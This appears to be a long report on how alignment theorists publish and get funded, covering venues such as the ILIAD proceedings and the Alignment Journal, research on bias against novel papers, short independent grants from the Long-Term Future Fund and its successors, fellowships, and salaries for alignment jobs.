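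The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) created a special track on alignment for its 2026 conference. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* scheduled final decisions about 14 weeks after the full-paper deadline. *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduced part of the call, whose list of topics begins with how to model diverse human preferences accurately. The list is open-ended, so a paper on self-modification would be eligible, but its author could not count on reviewers who had thought about the subject.

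Workshops are quicker and more welcoming to unusual topics. One workshop in July 2026 invited papers on mechanism design, bargaining and other economic approaches to alignment, and planned to notify authors a week after the deadline, which is too little time to check many long proofs. The Alignment Journal's organisers also complain that workshops are expensive to attend and don't provide the formal publications that help a career.

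### What a forum post is worth

Many theorists publish first, and sometimes only, on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where readers vote and comment on posts. This arrangement is partly deliberate. One team that wanted to build an online hub for alignment research said it might have invested in a conference or journal two decades earlier, but the internet had made a forum more attractive.

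A forum has advantages for early-stage research. A post appears immediately and can get its first comments within hours. The people who respond are those interested in the subject, whereas an editor choosing reviewers has to guess who they are. A large number of readers may also notice a problem that two reviewers would miss, and the author can then correct the post.

As a credential, a forum post shows that its author had an idea by a certain date and could explain it. The comments may show that able people took it seriously, but votes mostly measure popularity, and commenters don't have to work through the whole argument. The Alignment Journal's organisers say that all but the most popular work often gets no deep review from experts, and that experts receive little academic credit for reviewing on a forum. A university committee would have to read the discussion and work out which commenters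 knew the subject, which few committees will do for one applicant among many.

Some forum users are harsher. One argued that without machine learning's standards of rigour, the forums work like a weak social science, in which trends and celebrity help decide whose research people value. In this user's view, a researcher can then gain status by announcing a new direction, inventing terms for it, using mathematics that impresses readers without supporting a useful claim, and winning insiders' approval. Another thought the forum rewarded researchers much more for criticising other people's approaches than for finding useful ones of their own.

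These are impressions, and neither user offered data. The first user also thought that most people in the field cared too much about the problem to publish something only for their careers. But the incentive is plausible in a subject without agreed standards, because readers easily notice a memorable new term but need hours to appreciate a correct proof of a modest lemma.

Standing within the forums also means little to many people outside them. When a contest on two central alignment problems announced four judges, including Nate Soares, one commentator quickly looked up their publications and found only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among all four. The commentator considered at least one of the judges brilliant but warned that the panel would look very strange to machine learning researchers.

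### The ILIAD proceedings

ILIAD is a series of conferences on alignment with a mathematical focus. About 120 people attended the first, in Berkeley in August and September 2024, and the organisers held a second, called ODYSSEY, in August 2025. For the third, in 2026, they again planned a five-day event for more than 100 people, where participants could propose and lead sessions. Its topics included agent foundations, singular learning theory and scalable oversight.

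After the first conference, the organisers tried to turn some of the work into reviewed publications. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports that they published nine papers and that this took more than eight months, which they called "silly". They had worried about getting too few submissions, but they received enough, and the overall quality was good.

Reviewing was harder because the organisers assigned each author two other submissions at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They also struggled to apply a consistent standard. Everyone involved was interested in the mathematics of alignment, but an expert on singular learning theory is not necessarily a good judge of a paper on decision theory. When researchers in a field start from different foundations, each paper may have only a few suitable reviewers, and an editor has to look for them individually.

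For the second issue, the organisers aimed to finish within two months and offered to pay reviewers about $200 for a useful review and about $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable. They later estimated the average cost at about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers could not tell whether the reports were prompt because of the offer of payment or the conference deadline. As of April 2026, they had not paid the reviewers.

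The *Proceedings* let authors publish the same work elsewhere, before or afterwards. This protects an author who hopes to place a paper in a better-known journal. It also makes the *Proceedings* resemble a workshop, and a committee is likely to give a paper there about as much weight as a workshop paper.

#### Reviewer abstracts

The organisers' most original idea was to offer one reviewer of each accepted paper a further $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper, including its weaknesses and its relation to earlier work. The organisers asked reviewers to describe any deficiencies specifically and to avoid an overall verdict. The authors had to accept the abstract before it was published.

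Abram Demski's ODYSSEY paper shows how this could help a theorist. It continues his work on when an agent can trust its later selves, and deals with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it received its evidence. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, explained that Demski first defines a "fair" decision problem as one that can penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. Demski then proves that in certain fair problems, an agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. A second theorem gives conditions under which that expectation is justified.

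Herrmann warned that the formalism is dense and the assumptions strong, and that readers who want new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic because the main contribution is to clarify concepts by formalising them. A mathematician on a hiring committee might have noticed only that the proofs were easy. Herrmann's review, which carries his name, would at least tell that mathematician what else to look for.

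### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal grew out of this experiment. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run its operations as managing editors, and a senior editorial board makes the scholarly decisions. Its parent organisation is Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs ILIAD. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from NTT Research.

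The journal's eight senior editors include Kosoy, Daniel Murfet, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford. Its seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI. The academics matter for a theorist's career because a dean who doesn't know the journal can look up its editors.

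#### What it accepts

The Alignment Journal invites papers with claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, an impossibility proof, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong. It especially welcomes work on subjects including agent foundations and decision theory. It also invites negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Altair expected that his own results might be negative, and he would have found few other journals that invite them.

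Papers have to meet three criteria:

- correctness
- insight, which means that the paper improves people's understanding of intelligent systems
- value, which means that at least some alignment researchers could not currently read anything more useful.

The last criterion helps a small subject, since a paper does not have to interest the whole field. Editors will normally desk-reject, or turn down without review, benchmark papers, evaluations that make no theoretical advance, and interpretability results without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would therefore reject much of what the large conferences accept.

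The editors will also desk-reject some preparadigmatic work, including research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Theorists post many of these. While the journal was still in preparation, a reader asked whether it would accept very speculative philosophy, which he considered central to alignment. One of the organisers answered that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new technical journal. The published scope does include moral philosophy. But the journal has to be strict to become a useful credential, and that probably excludes work by researchers who have a promising confusion but no definition yet.

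#### Paid review

In their April 2026 plans, the Alignment Journal's organisers expected to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. They proposed this formula as a starting point:

payment = (100 + 20 × pages) × quality + 100 × weeks early + 300 if the reviewer writes the abstract

Quality is scored 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and reviews are due after four weeks. A reviewer would earn $600 for finishing an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early, and $1,500 for finishing an excellent one two weeks early with the abstract.

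The organisers thought an average payment of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable, because they estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They also saw a risk that outsiders would regard the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money, and that an editor would favour friends. Most people who work for government bodies such as UK AISI could not accept payment, but the journal would offer to donate the money to a charity of their choice.

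The journal also plans to announce submissions publicly and let researchers propose themselves as reviewers, because payment may persuade a busy expert to read a difficult paper but cannot create more experts on tiling. The editors could then find a suitable logician or economist they have never met, but people will be able to infer which papers the journal rejected. Authors also have to post their papers under their own names on a preprint server, so reviewers will know who wrote them. Reputation may therefore still affect how reviewers judge unknown researchers, as critics complain it does on the forums.

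#### Progress so far

In early September 2026, the journal was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is unconfirmed whether the open call began on time or whether the journal has published anything.

Authors who submit early take a risk. The journal is archival, so its version becomes the permanent one and the author cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference. A theorist with one strong result has to choose between a venue whose reviewers may understand it and a venue that committees already know. The organisers acknowledge that this may discourage people. Established researchers risk less than someone who needs the publication for the next job application, and they would help newcomers by submitting first.

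### How novel papers fare in other sciences

Researchers in many fields suspect that journals are biased against unfamiliar work. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tested part of this suspicion by tracking 15 years of citations to 661,643 research articles published in 2001. The articles came from Web of Science, a large index of journals.

They measured novelty through each article's references. First they listed the journals an article cited and formed every possible pair. Then they looked for pairs that no article since 1980 had cited together, and gave each new pair more weight if the two journals were far apart:

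novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

Two journals are similar if other articles tend to cite them alongside the same other journals. A 2001 article on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, shows how the measure works. It cited 42 indexed journals, which form 861 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, including a journal of gene expression paired with a journal of clinical psychiatry. The article's novelty score of 6.89 put it in the top 1 per cent of its field, the threshold for "highly novel". 89 per cent of all articles contained no new pair.

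Wang and colleagues compared articles in the same field, adjusting for international collaboration and the number of references and authors. Highly novel articles had 57 per cent higher odds of becoming one of the 1 per cent most cited in their field, which would raise a 1 per cent chance to about 1.6 per cent. They were also more likely to do badly, with 15 per cent higher odds of landing in the least cited tenth than in the middle of the distribution.

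Highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited over the first two years, and became more likely only from the fourth year. After statistical adjustments, they also appeared in journals with an Impact Factor about 17 per cent lower. Many committees use the Impact Factor, the average number of recent citations to a journal's articles, as a quick measure of quality. Without the adjustments, novel articles were in journals with somewhat higher Impact Factors.

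#### Do editors reject novel papers?

Wang and colleagues suggested that leading journals impede novel work. But they had data only on published articles, and authors may also have sent their unusual papers to less prominent journals in the first place.

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, could separate these explanations better because they had the submissions to 49 journals. They also measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the references. According to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), the data included 20,538 manuscripts sent to two biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 sent to 47 physics journals. Editors were more likely to accept the more novel manuscripts, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. An earlier version with the same title covered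 fewer journals. At the leading one, the acceptance rate was 18.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of submissions than for the least novel fifth. At a middle-ranking journal there was no consistent difference.

*The Right Job and the Job Right*, a 2019 working paper, also contradicts the idea of a general penalty for novelty. It found that highly novel papers tended to appear in top journals and collected over 40 per cent more citations. However, journals may take longer to process more novel papers. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) summarises research by Liang, Mao and Li that found this pattern across about 700,000 publications.

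On balance, the evidence does not support the claim that editors generally reject novel papers. The disadvantage may arise earlier, when researchers choose a project or look for money. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel research proposals.

#### What this means for alignment theory

None of these studies sampled alignment theory, and their measures fit it badly. To be in the 2017 study, an article had to appear in an indexed journal and cite at least two others. A paper on tiling that mostly cites forum posts and preprints might not qualify. The studies also covered unusual combinations of existing knowledge in fields that had journals, reviewers and readers. An editor at *Cell* knows whom to ask about a surprising manuscript. The main difficulty for alignment theorists has been a shortage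 of such editors rather than prejudice against new ideas, and a specialist journal can help with that shortage.

The citation results are more relevant because they depend less on editors' decisions. Highly novel articles had 95 per cent higher odds of being among the most cited in other fields, but no significant advantage in their own field, even after 15 years. A theorist in agent foundations would depend even more on citations from other fields, since very few people in the subject publish papers that could cite the work.

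Citations from other fields are also the slowest to arrive. In the 2017 study, articles of every kind received fewer citations a year from other fields than from their own for the first seven years. Someone who publishes in the first year of a three-year postdoctoral contract will have to apply for the next job about two years into the contract. At that point, a hiring committee cannot use citation counts to distinguish an important result from one that nobody will ever use.

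## Short independent grants as a substitute for a career

Many alignment theory researchers have lived on personal grants that cover three to twelve months. For years they usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which funded individuals directly and did not require a doctorate. Most of its managers had other main jobs, such as research or running organisations. According to its parent organisation, EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it.

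### From application to renewal

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, got his first grant in late 2019. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he wrote that each application took about a day. Most of the effort came earlier, because applicants had to convince the grant managers that they understood the alignment problem and had a real plan, and few could do that in the application alone. A reference from someone the managers trusted would also work, but newcomers seldom had one, so Wentworth advised them to publish their ideas on LessWrong before applying.

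The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the 16 months from January 2022, when the LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. The fund's managers rejected some applications immediately and evaluated the rest. They accepted half of those they evaluated, or 37.4 per cent of all applications, and the median response time was 29 days. The mean grant was about $37,000, but this includes retreats, a podcast and $200,000 for a forecasting website. A reader of Wentworth's post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) calculated that the median AI safety grant in 2022 was $19,000 at the LTFF and $239,000 at Open Philanthropy, which mostly funded organisations.

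Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, set researchers' pay at roughly 30 per cent below the industry rate. He also thought self-employed people should receive 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. If both rules apply, a grantee receives 84 to 98 per cent of the industry rate (0.7 × 1.2 to 0.7 × 1.4) before paying those costs.

Researchers could wait some time to be paid after a grant was approved. When Bergal and colleagues published their report, the LTFF had approved $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, who works on alignment, but had not yet paid it. The problems were worse after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose leaders had been generous donors to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. One of Wentworth's readers recalled that some grantees never received money FTX had promised, and that some organisations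 avoided spending what they did receive in case they had to give it back.

Grantees often reported their results in public posts, as Vanessa Kosoy did. The managers also explained some of their decisions in public, unless the grantee objected. In the 2022–23 period, 52 grantees objected.

A researcher who wanted to continue had to apply again. Turner received $30,000 in both 2020 and 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, and led a team of five that shared $115,411 in 2023. Habryka had never been enthusiastic about Turner's research directions, but he thought Turner had produced more insight than he expected, and he wanted to encourage work that showed him he might be wrong. He considered these grants probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years.

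Other researchers could lose their funding without doing anything differently, because the LTFF raised its standard at the end of 2022. Based on the fund's own ratings, the new standard would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year. In July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that still qualified. Wentworth had written in 2021 that the LTFF complained of too few good projects. By July 2023 he was hearing that money was short, and he suggested that applicants ask for less.

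*The Grant Decision Boundary*, a later list of disguised borderline cases from the Long-Term Future Fund, begins with a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research. Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)* gives an acceptance rate of 19.3 per cent for 2023, but the page is automatically generated, so this is weak evidence. The fund was still supporting individuals in the second quarter of 2025, when it granted $45,000 for three months of independent research on AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, which copies an entry from the fund's database.

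### The chance of an unbroken run

The table illustrates a hypothetical case in which each renewal has a 0.8 probability of success, independent of the others, and a researcher who has just won a grant wants to work for three years without a gap.

| Length of each grant | Renewals needed | Chance of no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 33% |
| 1 year | 2 | 64% |
| 18 months | 1 | 80% |
| 3 years | 0 | 100% |

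A researcher on six-month grants needs five renewals in a row to work for three unbroken years. If each renewal has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting all five is about 33 per cent. Raising that to 80 per cent would require about a 96 per cent chance at each renewal. An 80 per cent renewal rate is already more than twice the Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate for all applicants in 2022–23, although people with good results from an earlier grant presumably did better than average.

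In practice, renewals are not independent, because someone who wins one has a longer record to show next time. An established researcher is therefore more likely to have a long run than the table suggests. A second funder also improves the odds. If two funders each approved an application with a probability of 0.8, independently, at least one would do so 96 per cent of the time, and the chance of three unbroken years on six-month grants would rise from 33 to 82 per cent. But funders in this field are often short of money at the same time, and some depend on each other. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022, so a researcher who applied to both did not have two independent chances.

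Researchers may be able to continue their careers through a gap between grants by using savings or finding part-time work. People with children or debts will find it harder to take that risk.

### Where to apply after the Long-Term Future Fund

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explained its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He thought other funders now covered much of the same ground and that he and his colleagues had more valuable things to do. He also found that some of the grants he liked best, such as grants to individuals, were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Such grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he had begun to limit what he would consider. Many theorists have needed individual grants to support work they do alone.

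EA Funds had already paused its grantmaking the year before, from 1 June to 31 July, according to its report *Animal Welfare Fund*, which covers payouts in the second half of 2025. The pause lasted a third as long as a six-month grant.

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers planned to distribute about $2.8 million themselves and give the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has full-time staff, accepts applications from individuals at any time and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. However, EA Funds believes the field already has many programmes for developing people and needs more organisations, so a theorist who only wants to keep working alone is not the fund's ideal applicant. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for 27 grants of the LTFF's average size in 2022–23, and is trying to raise much more. Giving What We Can's *Our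 plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* treats it as a new fund that cannot be judged by the LTFF's record, which may slow donations.

Habryka has started a larger alternative, a funding platform called Lightcone Commons. His announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, describes a system in which evaluators rank projects and donors choose which evaluators to follow. When several donors support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations by 23 October 2026 and a new round every three months. Individuals can apply, and the platform provides fiscal sponsorship for work that counts as charitable. The first evaluators included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose loss of confidence in agent foundations had ended the positions at MIRI, but donors can follow other evaluators.

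The timetable is a problem for anyone who lives on six-month grants. A person who applies on the day of the deadline waits two months for a recommendation, and the donors then have up to two months to send the money. A person who applies a day later could wait seven months, which is longer than the grant would last. Some applicants may be able to avoid the wait, because the platform lets donors give chosen grantmakers a budget to spend immediately, but a researcher would have to find and persuade one of these grantmakers. The next round repays the money if it supports the same project.

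The other sources differ mainly in how well they suit individuals:

- Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", who choose projects on their own judgement. Their grants have included $5,000 for an alignment seminar and $100,000 for the research organisation Apart Research. Some theorists also use the site to appeal to donors directly, as Abram Demski has done.
- Patreon, which Demski tried after he left MIRI, takes a great many supporters to replace a salary.
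- The Survival and Flourishing Fund devotes its special 2026 rounds to climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, so a theorist would have to compete in the main round. According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, the main round has $14 million to $28 million and accepts only incorporated organisations.
- ACX Grants, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, funds projects of many kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, a success rate of 6.4 per cent.

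The Alignment Project offers much larger grants, typically £50,000 to £1 million according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But its first winners tended to be established academics, and an unaffiliated theorist would be competing against their track records.

### Costs that a salary hides

An employer usually pays part of the tax and insurance on a salary, often contributes to a pension, and continues to pay people who are ill or on holiday. A grantee has to cover all of this. Habryka estimated that self-employed people need 20 to 40 per cent more than employees to make up for it. By that estimate, the $90,000 or so that Wentworth expected to earn in 2021 was equivalent to a salary of roughly $64,000 to $75,000.

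Grantees also have no employer to sponsor a work visa, so they may be unable to move to Berkeley or London, where most potential collaborators are. Habryka says it is almost impossible to send money to people in some countries, including Russia and India.

Two grant applications a year would take Wentworth two days. Someone who needed a week for each would spend about 4 per cent of the working year on them, and more if some were unsuccessful. Waiting for an answer can be a bigger burden than writing the application. A person who lives on $5,000 a month needs $20,000 to get through a four-month wait, and has to save it from earlier grants.

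### Two careers

Wentworth built a successful career on grants. He worked as a data scientist until late 2018 and wrote about agency on LessWrong in his spare time. He then tried several other things for about a year before settling on alignment and winning his first grant. He had no graduate degree, but he describes his undergraduate courses as close to a doctoral programme.

EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists a $35,000 grant to Wentworth to develop tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds tend to describe the world with the same high-level concepts. Four of the LTFF's six managers gave his application the highest possible score. The grant was less than half of what he expected to earn that year, so he must have had other grants or income. In July 2023, more than three and a half years after his first grant, the LTFF was still funding his work.

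Richard Möhn tried to work in AI alignment for four years and then gave up. His account, *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), starts in April 2016, when he was a research student in Kagoshima, Japan. He experimented with learning systems that people can interrupt, and spent a lot of time looking for a job or internship at an alignment organisation. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. He began writing software, hoping it would persuade one organisation to hire him. He later applied to another, which turned him down, but he improved its program anyway.

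Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, paid for nine months of Möhn's research between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, or about $45,000 in total, and paid his own social insurance. Christiano did not continue the funding, and Möhn thought his results had not been good enough to compel him to. Möhn then applied to the LTFF and another fund, and both rejected him. The AI Safety Camp in Toronto, where newcomers work on research projects in teams, accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself while it ran. In March 2020 he announced that he was leaving to do software work.

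Möhn mainly blamed himself. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science, knew too little mathematics and machine learning, and had moved from one project to another without building on any of them. He also lived far from other alignment researchers and, for family reasons, did not want to move. When a reader of *I'm leaving AI alignment* asked what could have made the difference, he said he wished he had had a patient mentor in 2016 with time for a weekly call. He thought he would probably have continued if he had found more money.

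These two cases are weak evidence of how living on grants usually turns out. Wentworth was better prepared, and he wrote his account to encourage others to follow him. Möhn's research was mostly programming and machine learning, so he was not a typical theorist. Either man might have had the same success in a salaried post. People with an interesting success or failure are also more likely to write about it than people who took one grant and returned to their old jobs. A better test would follow everyone who received a first grant in a given year and count how many were still doing research five years later.

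The two accounts do show how a grant can help one person and not another. A grant gave Wentworth the time he needed, but Möhn also needed teaching, which a grant did not give him.

### What a grant replaces

A grant can provide a reasonable income. Turner received $220,000, a good year's pay by most standards, and Kosoy received $100,000 to cover half of her pay for two years. But most grants were far smaller, and a researcher who receives $19,000 will need another source of money within months.

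Grants provide very little job security because a grant ends unless a funder decides to pay for another. Employees can also lose their jobs, as the theorists at MIRI did, but only if their employer decides to end them. Independent researchers have complained that they could get money for a year or two but then had no plan except to look for a job at a large lab. They doubted that anyone could renew a grant every year for ten years, and expected trying to be very stressful.

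How much a grant helps a researcher get their next job depends on the funder's reputation with the employer. Habryka recommended Kosoy's grant because he had good references for her and because her comments in other discussions showed a deep understanding of alignment. He admitted that he had read relatively little of her main research and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. His decision was sensible, but a university committee that did not know him or the referees would learn little from it. Two unsuccessful years of independent research can also look like a gap in a CV, whereas even a mediocre doctorate comes with a title that employers recognise.

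A grant does not provide colleagues or mentors either. Adam Gleave, another of the LTFF's managers, set "a fairly high bar" for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He still supported a $60,000 grant for Adam Shimi, who wanted to spend a year moving from theoretical computer science to alignment. Shimi had two advantages that Möhn lacked. He had already learned to do research while earning a doctorate, and Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week.

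Gleave also liked that Shimi wanted to join an organisation and was looking for a post. A one-year grant makes sense for someone in that position, but much less for someone who has given up another career to learn the subject and has to spend most of the year doing so. When funders pay for a single project, they implicitly assume that the researcher has something to go back to. An academic who leaves for two years may be unable to return, and an agent foundations theorist has few other potential employers.

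### The case for short grants

Wentworth argues that independence suits a preparadigmatic field because such a field needs people who are not committed to the strategies of existing organisations. Employees and doctoral students usually start from a supervisor's view of the subject, while a grantee can start from a different one. Wentworth, for example, has drawn on economics, systems biology and statistical mechanics.

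Freedom from academic habits may be valuable too. Habryka regretted the formal presentation of Turner's theorems about why AI systems might seek power, because it led people to read too much into the results. He had often seen the same problem in work that researchers wrote partly to make the field respectable. A theorist who only has to convince a fund manager can present an idea only as formally as it warrants.

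Grants are also fast. In 2021 Wentworth usually heard back on his applications within a month, while most doctoral programmes admit students once a year. EA Funds points out that people who cannot get money quickly may choose something safer, such as a doctorate or an ordinary job, and some projects may never happen as a result.

A short grant can also be a cheap way to find out whether someone is suited to research: six months at Möhn's rate would cost $30,000. A doctorate can take six years, and defenders of grants argue that funders who worry about wasting a young person's time should worry more about graduate school. But students can leave early, so the risk does not grow in proportion to the length of the course. A doctorate also includes supervision, which helps a student interpret a disappointing year. A grantee with nobody to ask may not know whether the problem was too hard, the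 method was wrong or the work did not suit him, and Möhn took four years to decide.

These arguments are strongest for experienced researchers who already have an idea and some savings. They are weaker for newcomers, but newcomers were among the people most likely to depend on short grants because institutes seldom hired them.

### Evidence from the life sciences

If short grants are a poor basis for difficult research, longer and more forgiving ones should produce better results. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by comparing two ways of funding academic biologists in the United States.

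The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses researchers and lets them decide what to study. It appoints them for five years, is lenient at the first review, and reduces funding gradually if it does not renew an appointment. The National Institutes of Health mostly fund projects, typically for three to five years. Applicants must describe the project in advance, and renewal is difficult if it fails.

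Azoulay and his colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. They used award winners rather than average NIH grantees because HHMI picks scientists who are already outstanding. They gave more weight to the award winners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI group, then compared how each group's output changed after the date of appointment.

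HHMI's support appeared to increase the number of articles by 39 per cent, and the number in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The HHMI scientists also had more failures by their own earlier standards and moved into new topics more often, as one would expect if they were taking greater risks.

The study was not a randomised experiment, and HHMI may have chosen scientists for promise that their publication records did not show. HHMI's scientists also received generous budgets and prestige, so longer appointments cannot explain all of the difference. Both groups already had university posts, and even the shorter NIH grants lasted several times as long as a typical grant in alignment theory. The study therefore gives some reason to prefer five-year grants with lenient review to three-year grants with strict review, for accomplished scientists with laboratories. It did not include anyone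 who had to reapply after six months to pay the rent. Short funding may well put such people at a greater disadvantage, but they also need far less money than a laboratory, so a funder could try giving them longer grants at little cost.

### Fellowships, contracts and longer grants

Several programmes try to provide what short grants lack. The closest to agent foundations is Dovetail, Alex Altair's group. Dovetail (2026) advertised a ten-week fellowship for about four to six people, funded by the British research agency ARIA. Fellows would meet with the group two to five times a week and write up their work at the end. The fellowship was open to anyone from talented undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers who was ready for graduate-level mathematics. Dovetail paid applicants in the last stage of selection £200 to develop a research proposal.

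The fellowship offered the teaching that Möhn had wanted, but for only ten weeks. Dovetail estimated that newcomers take about six weeks to learn enough to see how the concepts relate to the research problems, which leaves about four weeks for research. It warned that big results seem to take longer than ten weeks. ARIA required everyone to live in the UK and finish by mid-August, and any extension depended on more money.

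Principia, a London group led by the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, offered six-month contracts to two or three people in early 2026. The group studies simple mathematical models of how neural networks learn, so its work is theory but not agent foundations. It provides colleagues, computing power and an office shared with other safety researchers. It preferred applicants with a doctorate but did not require one. Exceptional candidates could ask for twelve months from the start, and Principia was trying to raise money for longer appointments.

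Experimenters can choose from similar programmes with richer sponsors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes one that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, with a stipend, mentors and computing credits. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. It prefers empirically grounded work, so a theorist could apply but would not be an obvious choice.

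| Arrangement | Length | Pay | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail fellowship | 10 weeks | £30 an hour, or £12,000 full-time | UK residents only |
| Principia contract | 6 months | $40,000 to $50,000 | No visa sponsorship |
| OpenAI fellowship | About 5 months | Monthly stipend | Prefers empirical work |
| Kosoy's grant from the LTFF | 2 years | $100,000 | Covered half of her pay |

Mentoring often comes with short terms, as it does at Dovetail and Principia. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, thought short terms were a mistake for some researchers. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), he described people who connect exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. These researchers take years to develop, and he thought the ideal programme for them would last 12 to 24 months. MATS offered ten weeks with an optional four-month extension, and chose people to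 fit the interests of established mentors.

Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a nonprofit whose fellowship brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, because he saw it as a place for unusual basic research. He noticed that the large funders had moved away from agent foundations, and worried that PIBBSS was becoming more conventional too. Nora Ammann, who had led it until that June, confirmed that it now wanted theorists to have more contact with experiments. She had seen intriguing theoretical projects fail because the researchers could not test whether they were making progress. She was happy for 10 to 15 per cent of fellows to do empirical machine learning, but thought that more than 20 per cent might change the character of the programme. PIBBSS therefore remained open to theory, but a theorist who could not yet connect an idea to a real system might have found it harder to get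 support there than before.

Fiscal sponsorship can relieve researchers of some of the legal and financial administration that Möhn had to do himself. He now appears to work in fiscal sponsorship, since his profile beside *I'm leaving AI alignment* refers to projects "we're sponsoring" at an organisation called Ashgro. A sponsor also allows a small group of theorists to employ people and apply for larger grants, but the group still has to find donors, and the sponsor does not guarantee their pay.

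A multi-year personal grant is the simplest improvement, because it gives an experienced theorist more time without requiring anyone to build an institution. If each renewal had an 80 per cent chance of success, someone on two-year grants would have an 80 per cent chance of four unbroken years, compared with 21 per cent on six-month grants. Kosoy's two-year grant from the LTFF shows that funders were willing to do this for a theorist with strong references. But the grant covered only half her income, with MIRI paying the rest, and her present funding depends less on any single source.

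## Pay and prestige compared with empirical and industry alignment jobs

A theorist who lives on grants usually earns much less than a salaried alignment researcher. The size of the gap depends on the employer and, at the frontier labs, on shares, which can be worth several times the salary or very little.

### Advertised salaries

In September 2026, Resolution advertised for philosophers to work as research scientists in Berkeley, offering $236,000 at level 3, $346,000 at level 4, $451,000 at level 5, $670,000 at level 6 and $930,000 at level 7. People who can reliably finish a well-defined project usually join at level 3 or 4, and those who can lead a larger and vaguer area are likely to join at level 5. Resolution's *Research Engineer* posting lists the same salaries, so the agent foundations team is probably on the same scale. The Alignment Research Center offered most recruits $150,000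 to $400,000 in 2025.

Pay also varies widely among nonprofits that do experiments. FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* listing offers $120,000 to $190,000 for work on problems such as deception by AI models. METR, which measures what frontier models can do and how well people can monitor them, offers about $258,000 to $341,000 in its March 2026 listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*.

At the labs, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offers $350,000 to $500,000. Anthropic earlier advertised the same job at $315,000 to $340,000, so the top of the range has risen by almost half. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000, or about $329,000 to $355,000 at $1.32 to the pound. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* offers $295,000 to $500,000, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* offers $250,000 to $445,000.

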